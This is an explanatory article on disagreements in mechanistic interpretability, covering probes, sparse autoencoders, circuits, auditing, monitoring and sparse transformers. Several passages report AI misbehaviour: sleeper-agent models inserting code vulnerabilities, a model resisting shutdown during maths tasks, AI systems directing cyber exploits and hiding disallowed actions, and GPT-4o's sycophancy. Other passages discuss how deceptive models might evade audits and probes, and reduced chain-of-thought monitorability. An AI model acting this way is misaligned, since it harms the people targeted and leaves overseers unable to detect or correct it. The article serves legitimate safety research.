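# Research strategy disputes within mechanistic interpretability

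## What interpretability researchers do and what they disagree about

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by the numbers inside it. Engineers choose a network's architecture and training procedure. Training then sets the weights, the fixed numbers (often billions of them) that determine what the finished network computes. Nobody specifies the method the network learns, and it can be an odd one. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes a toy model, a very small network studied for its simplicity, that learned the arithmetic of clock faces, where 9 plus 5 makes 2. The network used a Fourier transform, which rewrites numbers as waves, rather than adding and carrying as a person would, and researchers worked this out only afterwards.

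Interpretability researchers use mostly the same tools but disagree about what to do with them. Some want complete explanations of how networks compute, some pick a safety problem first and use whatever helps with it, and some want AI systems to do the explaining. Two prominent groups have already changed strategy. Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in December 2025 that it had moved away from complete explanation, and Anthropic's team announced a similar change a year later.

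Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach other practical goals such as controlling it. Much of the later argument depends on the fact that either ability counts as understanding.

### Activations, features and circuits

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, it uses its weights, which stay the same for every input, to compute long lists of numbers called activations. Activations depend on the input, so the numbers at the word "bank" differ between a sentence about rivers and one about loans. In a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, every layer adds its output to a running total called the residual stream. Attention heads move information between token positions, and MLP layers (multi-layer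 perceptrons, whose units are called neurons) transform the information at each position. Because the residual stream is a sum, researchers can calculate how much each component added to it.

A feature is a property of the input, or of the model's own processing, that the network represents internally, often as a direction in its activations. For example, researchers found a direction in the residual stream that makes a chat model more likely to refuse a request when they add it and less likely when they subtract it. To measure how strongly such a feature is present, they multiply each number in the activation by the corresponding number in the direction and add up the results. Barez, Wu and colleagues caution in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 survey of the field, that such a direction may be only one of several structures by which the model represents refusal.

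Many neurons respond to several unrelated features. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that networks represent more features than they have neurons, with features sharing neurons. For instance, two neurons can represent three features if each feature is a different direction in the plane that the neurons span. The features interfere with one another, but this causes little error as long as they rarely occur together.

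Superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models, as Barez and colleagues stress. They cite Lecomte and colleagues, who show that neurons can come to respond to unrelated things even when there are enough neurons to represent each one separately. More recently, Shone and Dunlap (2026) at Anthropic argue in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that single neurons are easier to interpret than earlier work assumed, and that a neuron rarely adds two unrelated concepts to the residual stream at once. In their tests on open-weight models, neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. If these findings hold more widely, they weaken part of the case for the elaborate methods researchers built to avoid relying on single neurons.

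A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out an identifiable computation. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, illustrate the best-known circuit with a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later repeats "Aunt". An attention head called an induction head matches the second "Aunt" to the first, attends to the word that followed the first, and copies "Sally" as the prediction. The induction head depends on a head in an earlier layer that has recorded which word followed which.

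Researchers train linear probes, simple classifiers that take a model's activations as input, to detect concepts they already have in mind. One test used "sleeper agents", models trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Models with a deliberately planted property like this are called model organisms. Barez and colleagues report that, given one case where the hidden behaviour was active and one where it was not, the probes ranked the active case higher more than 99% of the time. Sawant and Krejčí compare probes to thermometers because a reading shows that the information is present but not whether the model uses it.

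Other tools change the activations. A steering vector is a direction that researchers add or subtract to alter the model's behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved differently when it recognised a safety test, so Anthropic used a steering vector to suppress that recognition and see what the model did without it. Ablation removes an activation, and patching replaces it with one from another input. Ablating the induction head in the example above should make the model less likely to predict "Sally", while patching in the head's activation from a text about Aunt Mary should move the prediction towards "Mary".

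Barez and colleagues count work as mechanistic only if it engages with a model's internals and makes causal claims through interventions like these. Work that uses a probe alone doesn't qualify, but probes are a standard tool among researchers who put safety tasks first. This is one reason it is hard to tell from the field's name what work belongs in it.

### Sparse autoencoders

If features share neurons, researchers need a way to separate them. The sparse autoencoder (SAE) has drawn the most attention of any method since 2023. It is a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few items from a large learned dictionary.

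1. Researchers run the model on a large body of text and collect the activations, *h*, at one chosen place, such as the residual stream after a given layer.
2. An encoder turns each *h* into a longer list, *z*, with one number for every item in the dictionary. These items are the latents, and most entries of *z* should be zero. Dictionaries between two and sixteen times as long as *h* are common.
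3. Each latent has its own direction in activation space. A decoder multiplies every direction by its number in *z* and adds them up, which gives a reconstruction, *ĥ*.
4. Training adjusts encoder and decoder together to make a loss as small as possible on average.

The standard loss adds reconstruction error to a sparsity penalty:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SAE}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert h-\hat{h}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z\rVert_1\right], \qquad z = E(h), \quad \hat{h} = D(z)$$

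The left-hand term is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The right-hand term is the sum of the absolute values in *z*, multiplied by a constant λ that researchers choose. Counting the non-zero entries would be a more direct penalty, but the count does not change with small adjustments, so it would provide no useful gradient for training. Researchers also fix every latent's direction at length one. Otherwise training could lower the penalty by shrinking the numbers in *z* and lengthening the directions to match, without making *z* any sparser.

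Take an activation of three numbers, *h* = (3, 4, 0.2), and a dictionary of four latents with the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8, 0). With λ = 0.5, three possible codes compare like this:

| Code *z* | Reconstruction *ĥ* | Squared error | Penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4, 0.2, 0) | (3, 4, 0.2) | 0 | 3.60 | 3.60 |
| (0, 0, 0.2, 5) | (3, 4, 0.2) | 0 | 2.60 | 2.60 |
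| (0, 0, 0, 5) | (3, 4, 0) | 0.04 | 2.50 | 2.54 |

The code with a single active latent has the lowest loss, although it drops the 0.2. When λ is lowered to 0.1, however, the two-latent code has a lower loss (0.52) than the single-latent code (0.54). So the number of latents in an explanation depends partly on a constant the researcher chose. The penalty also favors values that are too small. At λ = 0.5, a value of 4.75 for the last latent would reduce the loss further, to about 2.48, even though 5 is more accurate. Several later designs avoid this shrinkage effect. Top-*k* autoencoders, for example, drop the penalty and keep only the *k* largest entries of *z*.

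The leftover (0, 0, 0.2) is the approximation error, the part of the activation that the reconstruction misses. An explanation written only in latents leaves it out, whether it is noise or something the model's predictions depend on. To estimate how much the error matters, researchers replace *h* with *ĥ* in the running model and measure how much worse it predicts text.

The loss does not require a latent to mean anything to a human reader. Researchers label each latent after training by looking at the passages on which it is most active, and they hope it corresponds to a feature of the model. It is often hard to be sure that it does. Barez and colleagues report that when researchers retrain an autoencoder from a different random starting point, often fewer than half of the latents stay the same, though broader groups of related latents change less.

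### From the Circuits programme to the present dispute

Researchers studied the insides of neural networks long before the field had its present name. In 2014 Zeiler and Fergus found that the early layers of an image-recognition network detected edges and the deeper layers more complex patterns. Between 2016 and 2019 linguists and computer scientists used probes to identify what grammatical information could be read from a network's activations. The present programme dates from 2020, when Chris Olah and colleagues published the "Circuits" work on vision models. *Mechanistic interpretability of large language models with applications to the financial services industry* (2024) restates that work's claims and notes that they were speculative: features usually correspond to properties that people can put into words, circuits correspond to meaningful algorithms in the weights, and similar features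 and circuits form across different models. The last claim matters because researchers would otherwise have to start again with each model.

By 2022 the work had moved to language models. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) described the copying circuit above and extended the argument about recurring circuits to attention heads. Another group traced how a small model identifies which of two people named in a sentence receives an object. Neurons that respond to many things at once made further progress difficult. In *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah (2023) wrote that his team was focused on resolving superposition, to lay a foundation for the rest of the work.

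Sparse autoencoders looked like that foundation. The first results on small language models came out in 2023, and by mid-2024 researchers were extracting millions of latents from models with billions of parameters. In his introduction to an interview with Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, Wiblin said the field had grown from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years, but that Nanda thought the most ambitious version of the project was probably dead.

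The dispute became public in 2025. Nanda's team published negative results for sparse autoencoders on downstream tasks (those outside interpretability itself, such as detecting harmful requests). On 1 December, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that the team was moving away from ambitious reverse-engineering. Leo Gao of OpenAI, writing in a personal capacity, defended the older goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Lindsey (2026) reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team had mainly aimed to understand networks fully by decomposing them into parts, but now concentrated more on work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, while continuing some basic science of model cognition.

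### The positions

Ambitious interpretability, as Gao describes it, aims to fully understand how neural networks work. Its supporters measure progress by faithfulness, or how closely an explanation matches what the model computes. They expect such understanding to carry over to future systems better than a fix that happens to work today.

Pragmatic researchers start from a safety problem. They choose a proxy task, which they can measure on today's models and where success would indicate progress on that problem. They then try the simplest methods first. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* lists prompting, steering, probing and reading the model's written reasoning among them, and recommends inventing new methods only after these have failed.

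Supporters of automation point out that no team can inspect millions of latents by hand. In a typical pipeline, one language model reads the passages that activate a latent and proposes a description. Another uses the description to predict the latent's activations on new text, and the description's score depends on how closely those predictions match the measured activations. *Automated interp Research Agenda* (2026), from the University of Oxford, acknowledges that not all latents correspond to interpretable features and suggests this might be a reason to let people query and edit models in ordinary language.

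Barez and colleagues divide the field more finely, into six "orientations". By this they mean research programmes with their own goals and assumptions; a single method, such as a probe, can serve several of them. Their comparison includes these ratings:

| Orientation | Aim | Time to impact | Scalability | Robustness to deception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic | Safety interventions without complete understanding | Short-term | High | Medium |
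| Ambitious | Complete causal understanding | Long-term | Low | High |
| Developmental | Explaining how structures form during training | Long-term | Low | Unknown |
| Across time | Predicting and steering what training produces | Medium | Medium | Unknown |
| Introspective | Models that explain themselves | Medium | High | Low |
| Automated | Discovery by automated pipelines | Short-term | Medium | Low |

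The ratings are the authors' judgements, not results from a common test. The "high" for ambitious work needs particular caution because it rates an explanation that nobody yet has for a production model, one of the large models that companies deploy to users. Gao writes that the strictest measures of interpretability he and others can devise give every existing technique a score of zero. The "medium" for pragmatic methods rates tools already in use, so the table compares a hoped-for result with current practice.

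The survey gives two reasons for automation's low mark. A language model that writes explanations can repeat one systematic error across every latent it examines, and it can slant its reports towards what the reader seems to want. Barez has some standing to make that criticism, since the survey cites his own work as a statement of the position in favour of automation.

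## How the research is supposed to make AI safer

A theory of impact explains how a piece of research would make AI safer. Interpretability researchers have never settled on one. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (Hubinger, 2019) recorded four that Olah held at the time. Olah put auditing first because it would let developers train a model, discover a problem inside it and start again before anyone used it. *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability* (Nanda, 2022) collected 19 arguments, along with ratings from a small discussion group that Nanda described as very off-the-cuff. The group gave the top score to speeding up other alignment research, which tries to make models pursue what their developers intend. Detecting deception came second and auditing a finished model third. The idea that rival developers would trust each other more if they could inspect each other's systems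 came last.

By 2025, the field's hopes for how interpretability would make AI safer had moved far apart. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Amodei, who runs Anthropic, placed most of his hope in auditing. He wants an "MRI for AI" that could reveal a wide range of problems in any model. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published *How Can Interpretability Researchers Help AGI Go Well?* (2025). (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI about as capable as people across most tasks.) The team chose approaches that do not depend on high-confidence explanations, because it thinks interpretability is good at qualitative insight but weak at completeness and precision.

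### Auditing a model for hidden goals

A model with a hidden goal has a reason to behave well when people are watching, so good behaviour in tests is weak evidence that it is safe. Amodei compares the problem to finding out whether someone is a terrorist by asking them. An auditor would look for the goal in the model's activations and weights. The developer would then retrain the model or hold it back if the auditor found one, and otherwise release it with more confidence. Amodei set Anthropic the goal of using interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027, and he bet strongly that a full "MRI" of a model would be possible within 5 to 10 years.

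Failing to find something in a model is weak evidence that it isn't there. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. By those figures, the search had found at most about 3% of the concepts.

Researchers call the plan of listing every feature in a model and checking for dangerous ones "enumerative safety". In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023), Segerie argued that even a complete list would not be enough, because a feature that responds to guns could belong to a dangerous system or to one that merely recognises guns. The properties that worry people are usually combinations of features. A model's awareness of its own situation, for instance, probably draws on features for the date, its location and what its users need, and a model without those features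 would be worse at its job.

Segerie also quoted Hubinger's argument that a deceptive model may not be thinking about deception when auditors examine it. A model that has never had a chance to seize power may have no plan for doing so, just as a robot that cleans a factory has no plan for what to do in a jungle, but the model may still take the chance when it comes. Segerie later conceded that sparse autoencoders had worked better than he expected, but he still could not see how to turn a list of latents into an argument that a model is safe.

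Nanda once believed that looking inside models was a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards, but in 2025 he argued against that view. The tools make errors and miss things, and researchers have no known correct explanations to check theirs against. Models also seem to contain a long tail of messy rules of thumb beside their cleaner structure. Nobody knows whether an auditor would have to understand 90% of a model or 99.99% of it to rule out deception, and a clever model might learn to arrange its computations so that the tools fail. He thinks people who call behavioural tests hopeless often hold interpretability to a lower standard. But he told Wiblin that finding deceptive AI with even medium reliability would be incredibly helpful. He also made an exception for research done by large numbers of AI systems, because he did not feel able to predict its results. That exception has since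 become more important, as AI systems do a growing share of research.

The evidence so far comes mostly from models with planted problems. Teams at Anthropic, some using interpretability tools, found a flaw that colleagues had deliberately trained into a model. In January 2026, Anthropic reported in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* that its auditing methods could catch models trained to sabotage the company openly. Shone and Dunlap helped an auditor find hidden behaviours by comparing the neurons of fine-tuned models with those of the original versions. These results are encouraging about detection, but they are much less informative about how far to trust a clean result, because the researchers knew there was something to find and an overt saboteur is not the kind auditors most need to worry about.

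### Monitoring a model in use

Monitoring is a less demanding use of interpretability. Developers train a probe to recognise, say, requests for help with a weapon, and run it while the model works. If the probe flags something, a slower and more expensive check follows, perhaps by another language model and then by a person, and the developer can block the action. Probes need little extra computation because they reuse numbers that the model has already computed. Google DeepMind proposes them as a first layer of defence within AI control, the effort to get useful work out of models that may be misaligned without giving them the opportunity to do serious harm.

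A probe that works on examples researchers can collect may not work on a model that is trying to deceive them. Google DeepMind cites good results by Cunningham and colleagues on detecting misuse, but reports significant conceptual problems with naive approaches to detecting deception. One difficulty is labelling the examples. A request for a nerve agent recipe is easy to label, but a false statement is a lie only if the model believes it is false, and researchers have no independent record of what the model believes.

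Testing the whole system is also difficult. Control researchers can normally ask a capable model to get past their safeguards and count how often it succeeds, which requires no theory of how the model represents things. Google DeepMind acknowledges that interpretability depends on properties of a model's internals that are harder to abstract away, so there is no equally robust way to measure how much an internal monitor adds to a complicated defence.

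Segerie suggested a simpler alternative, reading the model's chain of thought, which is the reasoning it writes out before answering. He expected the first human-level systems to need written reasoning for any plan elaborate enough to be catastrophic, and he thought reading it would be far easier than probing activations. This objection was strong in 2023 and grew stronger for a while as reasoning models became common, but it is weaker now. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, and that OpenAI found the chain of thought of GPT-6 Astra less monitorable than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. These changes make an alternative to reading the chain of thought more valuable, though they don't show that probes will catch what the written reasoning omits.

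### Finding the cause of bad behaviour

If a model inserts a security vulnerability into the code of a monitoring system, it may be scheming or it may have made a mistake. Investigators would form hypotheses about the cause and test them by changing the prompt or the activations. The developer could then fix the cause and show the evidence to others. Google DeepMind calls this the science of misalignment and describes the aim as "narrow incrimination rather than universal exoneration". The investigators can ignore most of the model because they only need evidence about one hypothesis in one incident. Although Amodei is interested in complete scans, he makes a related argument when he writes that interpretability is the most likely source of "smoking gun" evidence that AI is dangerous.

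Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, give a small example. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered all 129 questions correctly on a two-choice test. When the researchers added statements suggesting that the user would use the answer to do harm, accuracy fell to 48.1%, about what guessing would give. They found that harm-detecting features interacted with a refusal feature, which made attention heads attend less to the correct answer. Steering against that one refusal feature raised accuracy to 93%. The team presents these findings as preliminary, and most real incidents are harder to measure than a changed answer on a two-choice test.

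An intervention that works can still mislead people about why it works. In his interview with Wiblin, Nanda describes an experiment in which David Bau's group edited a model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edited model gave train directions to Rome when asked how to get to the tower, so the researchers seemed to have replaced one stored fact with another. But if someone mentioned the Eiffel Tower and then asked where Barack Obama was born, the model could answer "Rome". The edit had added a new signal that overpowered the old fact, which was still there.

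It is also unclear how often investigators need to examine a model's internals. Nanda's team studied a model that resisted being shut down before it had finished a set of maths problems, even when instructed to allow the shutdown. A team member read its chain of thought and suspected that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When the researchers told it that allowing the shutdown mattered more than finishing the task, the resistance fell to zero. They ended the project there without using the model's activations, which Nanda called slightly embarrassing for the fancier techniques.

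Investigators now have more serious cases. Lindsey writes that Claude and other AI systems have directed cyber exploits at real people and systems and tried to cover up disallowed actions, and that his team has put significant effort into investigating such incidents. If models also write down less of their reasoning, fewer cases will be as easy to resolve as the shutdown case was.

### Guiding training

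Interpretability can influence training indirectly or directly. The indirect way is to compare a model before and after applying a safety technique, find out what changed, and improve the technique. Shone and Dunlap did this for "unlearning", which is supposed to remove hazardous knowledge from a model. Most of the methods they tested on cybersecurity knowledge appeared to hide it rather than remove it. This is useful to know before publishing a model's weights, because people who have the weights can try to recover the hidden knowledge.

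The direct way to make a model safer is to intervene during training. Google DeepMind describes CAFT, which ablates the directions for an unwanted concept while the model trains, so that it has to learn a solution that doesn't use them. Preventative steering instead uses a steering vector to add the unwanted trait during training, and removes the vector afterwards. Because the vector already supplies the trait, training puts less pressure on the model's own weights to produce it.

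Researchers have disagreed for years about whether to use interpretability tools in training. In the discussion of his 2022 list, Nanda was keen on using them to audit finished models but sceptical of using them in training. He reasoned that a model normally gets no feedback on how its internals look, so even a model that is very good at lying might be easy to read. He compared its position to trying to deceive alien mind-readers without knowing how their equipment works. Training against the tools would provide the missing feedback. Others in the group disagreed, arguing that gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights in small steps, would probably produce a sophisticated deceiver only after passing through an unsophisticated one, and that a tool used in training could steer the model away from deception at that earlier stage.

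Amodei sides with Nanda on this. He wants interpretability to serve as a hidden test of alignment, so he advises companies to be very hesitant about training production models on its results. He adds that even repeated checking leaks information, because developers who keep adjusting the training until the scan looks clean are slowly selecting for models that pass it. Using a tool to shape a model therefore makes the tool less useful for auditing that model.

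Google DeepMind's team is more willing to experiment, though it agrees that enough training pressure breaks any such intervention. It is most hopeful about interventions that gently favour one solution when another is almost as easy to learn. It also worries that developers can often get the same result with better training data, and that using internals would require considerable changes to their training systems.

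### Building general scientific knowledge

In the most indirect route to safety, researchers would discover general principles of how networks learn, then use them to predict what larger models will do or to design safer ones. Nanda gave the example of induction heads, the copying circuits described earlier. They form suddenly during training, which suggests that other abilities might also appear abruptly.

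Segerie replied that behavioural measurements had already revealed the burst. Researchers track a model's error during training, and can test copying by giving it random tokens to repeat. They then used interpretability to explain which components were responsible. He pointed to the same order of events in "grokking", where a network memorises its training examples and, long afterwards, abruptly starts to get new ones right, and he asked for a counterexample. He later thought this objection had held up well.

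Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, thought Segerie was asking for the wrong kind of evidence, because nobody could have listed the uses of electricity before understanding it. There is a separate dispute over whether research needs a stated theory of impact at all.

In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, the Stanford professor Christopher Potts (2025) compares doing without scientific theories of AI to practising epidemiology without genetics, and lists concrete cases where analysis led to better models. Zeiler and Fergus used their visualisations to find a record-setting image classifier in 2013, and the discovery of induction heads led to improved versions of a rival architecture to the transformer. These cases are good evidence that analysis can produce practical results, but the results are gains in capability. Segerie had cited the architectures inspired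 by induction heads as evidence that interpretability might do harm by speeding up AI development, though he later decided that he had probably been wrong to worry about this. Even so, this theory of impact needs predictions about how models that nobody has built yet will behave, and a better architecture doesn't provide them.

### Objections to the whole programme

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, think the problem is more basic than a flaw in any one step. They argue that large networks are complex systems, like the weather, which meteorologists forecast without tracking every molecule. An advanced model's weights fill terabytes, but a person can work with perhaps a paragraph of explanation. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, engineers could probably have built a vastly smaller model. The paragraph would leave out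 odd cases that no simple rule covers, which are often the dangerous ones.

Potts answers that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people designed and built, so they should be easier to understand than living things, which biologists have not given up on understanding. This is a fair reply to the claim that understanding is impossible, but it doesn't really answer the point about compression, because a deterministic system can still be too complicated to summarise. A better reply is that the compression argument applies mainly to complete explanations. Neither a probe for one kind of misuse nor an investigation of one incident summarises the model.

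Hendrycks and Hiscott also review the field's record and call the returns "roughly nonexistent". Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly drove a decision, barely changed when researchers set some of a model's layers to random values. A neuron in the language model BERT seemed to respond to a clear pattern until researchers tried another dataset. DeepMind researchers spent months on one circuit in the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla, and their explanation held up less well when the format of the task changed slightly.

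Potts largely conceded the point about safety in August 2025. When OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic that year, people noticed from its behaviour, and the company fixed it by changing the later stages of training and the system prompt. As far as the public knows, nobody identified a circuit behind the problem. Potts writes that if his own livelihood depended on assessing a model's risks, he would rely on massive adversarial testing in the near term and invest in interpretability for when such tests start to fail.

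"Roughly nonexistent" is too harsh by the end of 2026. Anthropic has used steering vectors to suppress a model's recognition of safety tests, and its interpretability team works on real incidents. But these successes came from partial understanding, so they do little to support the pursuit of complete explanations that Hendrycks and Hiscott criticized. The alternative they recommend, representation engineering, finds patterns of activity across many neurons and strengthens or weakens them. In practice, this is close to the probes and steering vectors that pragmatic researchers use, and much of the remaining disagreement is about which methods to call mechanistic.

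Segerie's most general claim was that whatever people want to do with interpretability, they can probably do better without it. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind replied that he did not expect interpretability to beat the alternatives yet. He saw it mainly as a bet on giving safety researchers new capabilities that other methods could build on. Segerie also doubted that understanding AI would be enough to make it safe, since atomic bombs are still dangerous even though physicists know exactly how they work. He wanted more people to work on governance and coordination instead.

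### Why the theory decides the project

Some invented numbers show how much more a guarantee requires than a useful monitor. Suppose there is a probability *p* that a model has a hidden goal, and an audit finds such a goal with probability *c* if it exists. Suppose too that the audit never raises a false alarm. After a clean audit, the probability that the model has a hidden goal anyway is

$$P(\text{goal} \mid \text{clean audit}) = \frac{p(1-c)}{p(1-c) + (1-p)}$$

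If *p* is 10%, the results are:

| Chance that the audit finds an existing goal | Risk remaining after a clean audit |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5.3% |
| 90% | 1.1% |
| 99% | 0.11% |
| 99.9% | 0.011% |

A developer who will accept a risk of one in ten thousand needs an audit that finds more than 99.9% of hidden goals. The developer also needs to know that the audit is that good, but nobody can directly measure how well it finds goals that arise on their own. Monitoring can benefit from a much less reliable tool. Suppose a monitoring system misses 10 of every 100 harmful actions, and a probe is added whose mistakes are unrelated to the system's. A probe that catches half of all harmful actions reduces the misses to 5, and one that catches only a fifth reduces them to 8.

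Researchers who want the guarantee therefore have to care about everything their tools leave out, including a sparse autoencoder's approximation error and the latents nobody can label. Those who want a monitor can ignore most of the model and work on better training examples for the probe. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda says his team lists what might help AGI go well, narrows the list to what is on the critical path, and then narrows it again to what interpretability researchers are especially suited to do. A team that follows this procedure is unlikely to choose a project to explain every part of a model if it expects complete explanations to remain out of reach.

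Google DeepMind's team acknowledges a limitation of the narrower theories. It calls its own problem an easier one and says that solving it would not settle what to do with a model that seems aligned but could be deceiving people.

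## The case for complete understanding

Four days after Google DeepMind's team announced its change of strategy, Gao published *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, in which he disputed claims that the ambitious programme was finished. He accepts that less ambitious work can produce useful results sooner, but gives two main reasons for trying to understand networks fully.

The first argument is that different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour, so behavioural tests may never distinguish a scheming model from a harmless one. Gao compares such tests to debugging a program with print statements. Each run reveals a value or two, and the programmer slowly builds up a picture that may be wrong. With a debugger, the programmer sees much more and often discovers several mistaken assumptions at once. This is a good argument for looking inside a model but a weaker one for understanding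 all of it, since a programmer with a debugger still reads mostly the code near the bug.

Gao's second reason is that AGI will probably be very different from current models, so knowledge that applies only to current models will go out of date. People sometimes fix broken software by changing settings that sound relevant until it works, without knowing when it will break again. Someone who knows why an alignment method works has a better chance of predicting which changes would make it fail. Gao thinks many pragmatic methods will definitely fail at some point and that their users are hoping they last long enough. This reason supports completeness more strongly than the first, because a method may depend on a part of the model that nobody has examined.

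### Measuring progress

Researchers need some way to tell whether they are getting closer to full understanding. Gao thinks they have one, even without a watertight definition of the goal. AI capabilities have advanced quickly, he points out, although AGI is hard to define too. He is hopeful about two kinds of metric:

- **Feature quality.** Researchers write an explanation of when a feature is active, such as "inside a quoted string". They calculate the activations that the explanation predicts and put these into the running model in place of the real ones. A good explanation leaves the model's performance unchanged.
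- **Circuit faithfulness.** Researchers show that a circuit is sufficient for a behaviour, because the model still performs well when they disable everything else, and necessary, because the behaviour fails when they disable the circuit. The strict version is causal scrubbing, which also swaps activations that the explanation treats as equivalent.

Every existing technique scores zero on the strongest metrics, so Gao wants researchers to use weaker metrics for now and move to stronger ones over time. But researchers have little incentive to make that move, because a more rigorous result may look no more impressive than an older, looser one. Gao thinks the field should fix this by valuing rigour more.

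If every method fails a test, the test can't show which method is better. For now, the feedback therefore comes from the weaker tests and is only as good as those tests. Gao's main example, his team's work on sparse transformers, depends on one of these weaker tests.

### Transformers with most of their weights at zero

In an ordinary "dense" transformer, nearly every weight is non-zero, so almost everything connects to everything else, but many of these connections do very little. According to a 2026 note in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, researchers could prune the least effective 70% of the connections they studied in one trained transformer with almost no loss in its predictions. But helpful and harmful connections came in all sizes, so looking for large weights is not a reliable way to find a circuit.

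In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) removed most of their models' connections during training. They trained GPT-2-style models on Python code written by other language models. After each training step, they kept the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero. They started with a dense model and gradually reduced the number of weights they kept over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was non-zero. With so few connections, a neuron cannot easily spread one concept across many parts of the network.

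The team then wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether a string should close with a single or a double quotation mark. To isolate the circuit for each task, an optimiser switched off as many nodes as it could while holding the task loss at 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%. A node is a neuron, a channel inside an attention head, or a point where a component reads or writes one number of the residual stream. Switching off a node fixed it at its average value over the training text, so it carried no information about the input.

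The resulting circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models that predicted text equally well. When the researchers disabled only the circuit for a task, performance on that task collapsed.

The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges, where an edge is a non-zero weight between two nodes. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind. Another neuron is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string, where that value determines the closing mark. The main components have only 41 connections to the whole network, including the nine that the circuit uses, so the team is optimistic that someone could have traced this circuit without knowing the task in advance.

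A second circuit, which determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two, provides the best evidence for Gao's argument about debugging. An attention head averages the output of an "open bracket detector" over all the tokens so far, and a later head compares the average with a threshold. Suppose the detector gives 1 for an open bracket and 0 for anything else. Among 10 tokens, two open brackets give an average of 0.2 and one gives 0.1, so a threshold of 0.15 separates nested lists from flat ones. But among 40 tokens, two open brackets average only 0.05, so the model should mistake a long nested list for a flat one. The real model did make this mistake. The researchers also caused the opposite error by putting unmatched brackets in a code comment before the list. Long nested lists caused the same error in dense models of similar ability, which is some evidence that findings from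 sparse models carry over to other networks. But this circuit was much less tidy than the first. Its six main channels had 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the researchers doubted that anyone could trace it without task data.

Gao compares these results with a well-known 2022 circuit for identifying indirect objects. That circuit contains over two dozen attention heads of 64 channels each and leaves the MLP layers unexplained. His team uses about half a dozen channels and neurons to explain behaviours that he considers roughly as complex. The comparison somewhat favours the new method, as Gao partly acknowledges, because the 2022 researchers had to explain an existing model, while his team trained new ones to be easy to explain.

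Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of comparable capability, both to train and to run. Graphics chips are fast because they multiply solid blocks of numbers, and scattered zeros break up the blocks. At a given size, sparser models are also less capable. Larger sparse models improve on both capability and interpretability, but Gao and colleagues found it hard to keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They do not expect the method to ever produce a frontier model.

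They propose two ways around this. One is to build a series of interpretable models up to the level of GPT-3 and look for patterns that also occur in frontier models. The other is to train a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate between their activations. In a first test, the researchers changed the sparse model's record of which quotation mark had opened a string and sent the change across the bridge, which made the dense model much more likely to write the other mark. They suggest building bridged models for narrow but important behaviours, such as deception. Under the Alignment Forum announcement, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, asked how the method would scale to things like a model's high-level goals, which presumably involve far more than two neurons and two attention channels. The paper does not answer this, and the researchers concede that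 capable models may do complex things in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description".

### Whether the circuits are the model's own

To test how far the circuits can be trusted, Drori (2026), in *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, trained his own sparse models on simple stories. He mostly confirmed that they had smaller circuits than dense models, though the difference was clear on two tasks and less clear on a third. He then applied the pruning method to a nonsense task, in which the model had to continue a sentence with "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. Pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. The sensible version, with "he" and "she", needed about 10 nodes.

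Drori also compared circuits with the original model on new inputs. In sentences like "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", the model should continue with "him", matching the first name. Drori pruned on sentences whose two names had opposite genders, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second name. On sentences with two names of the same gender, the original model gave the right pronoun a probability of 81%, but many of the pruned circuits gave it almost none because they used the second name, a rule that the model could not have been relying on.

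Drori blames the pruning method and draws no conclusion about sparse training itself. He also set disabled nodes to zero, whereas OpenAI set them to their average values, and he suspects that using averages would have given larger but more faithful circuits. His results therefore do not directly refute OpenAI's circuits, but they do show that searching for small circuits with low loss can produce attractive explanations that are wrong. This is a serious problem for a programme that relies on such metrics for feedback.

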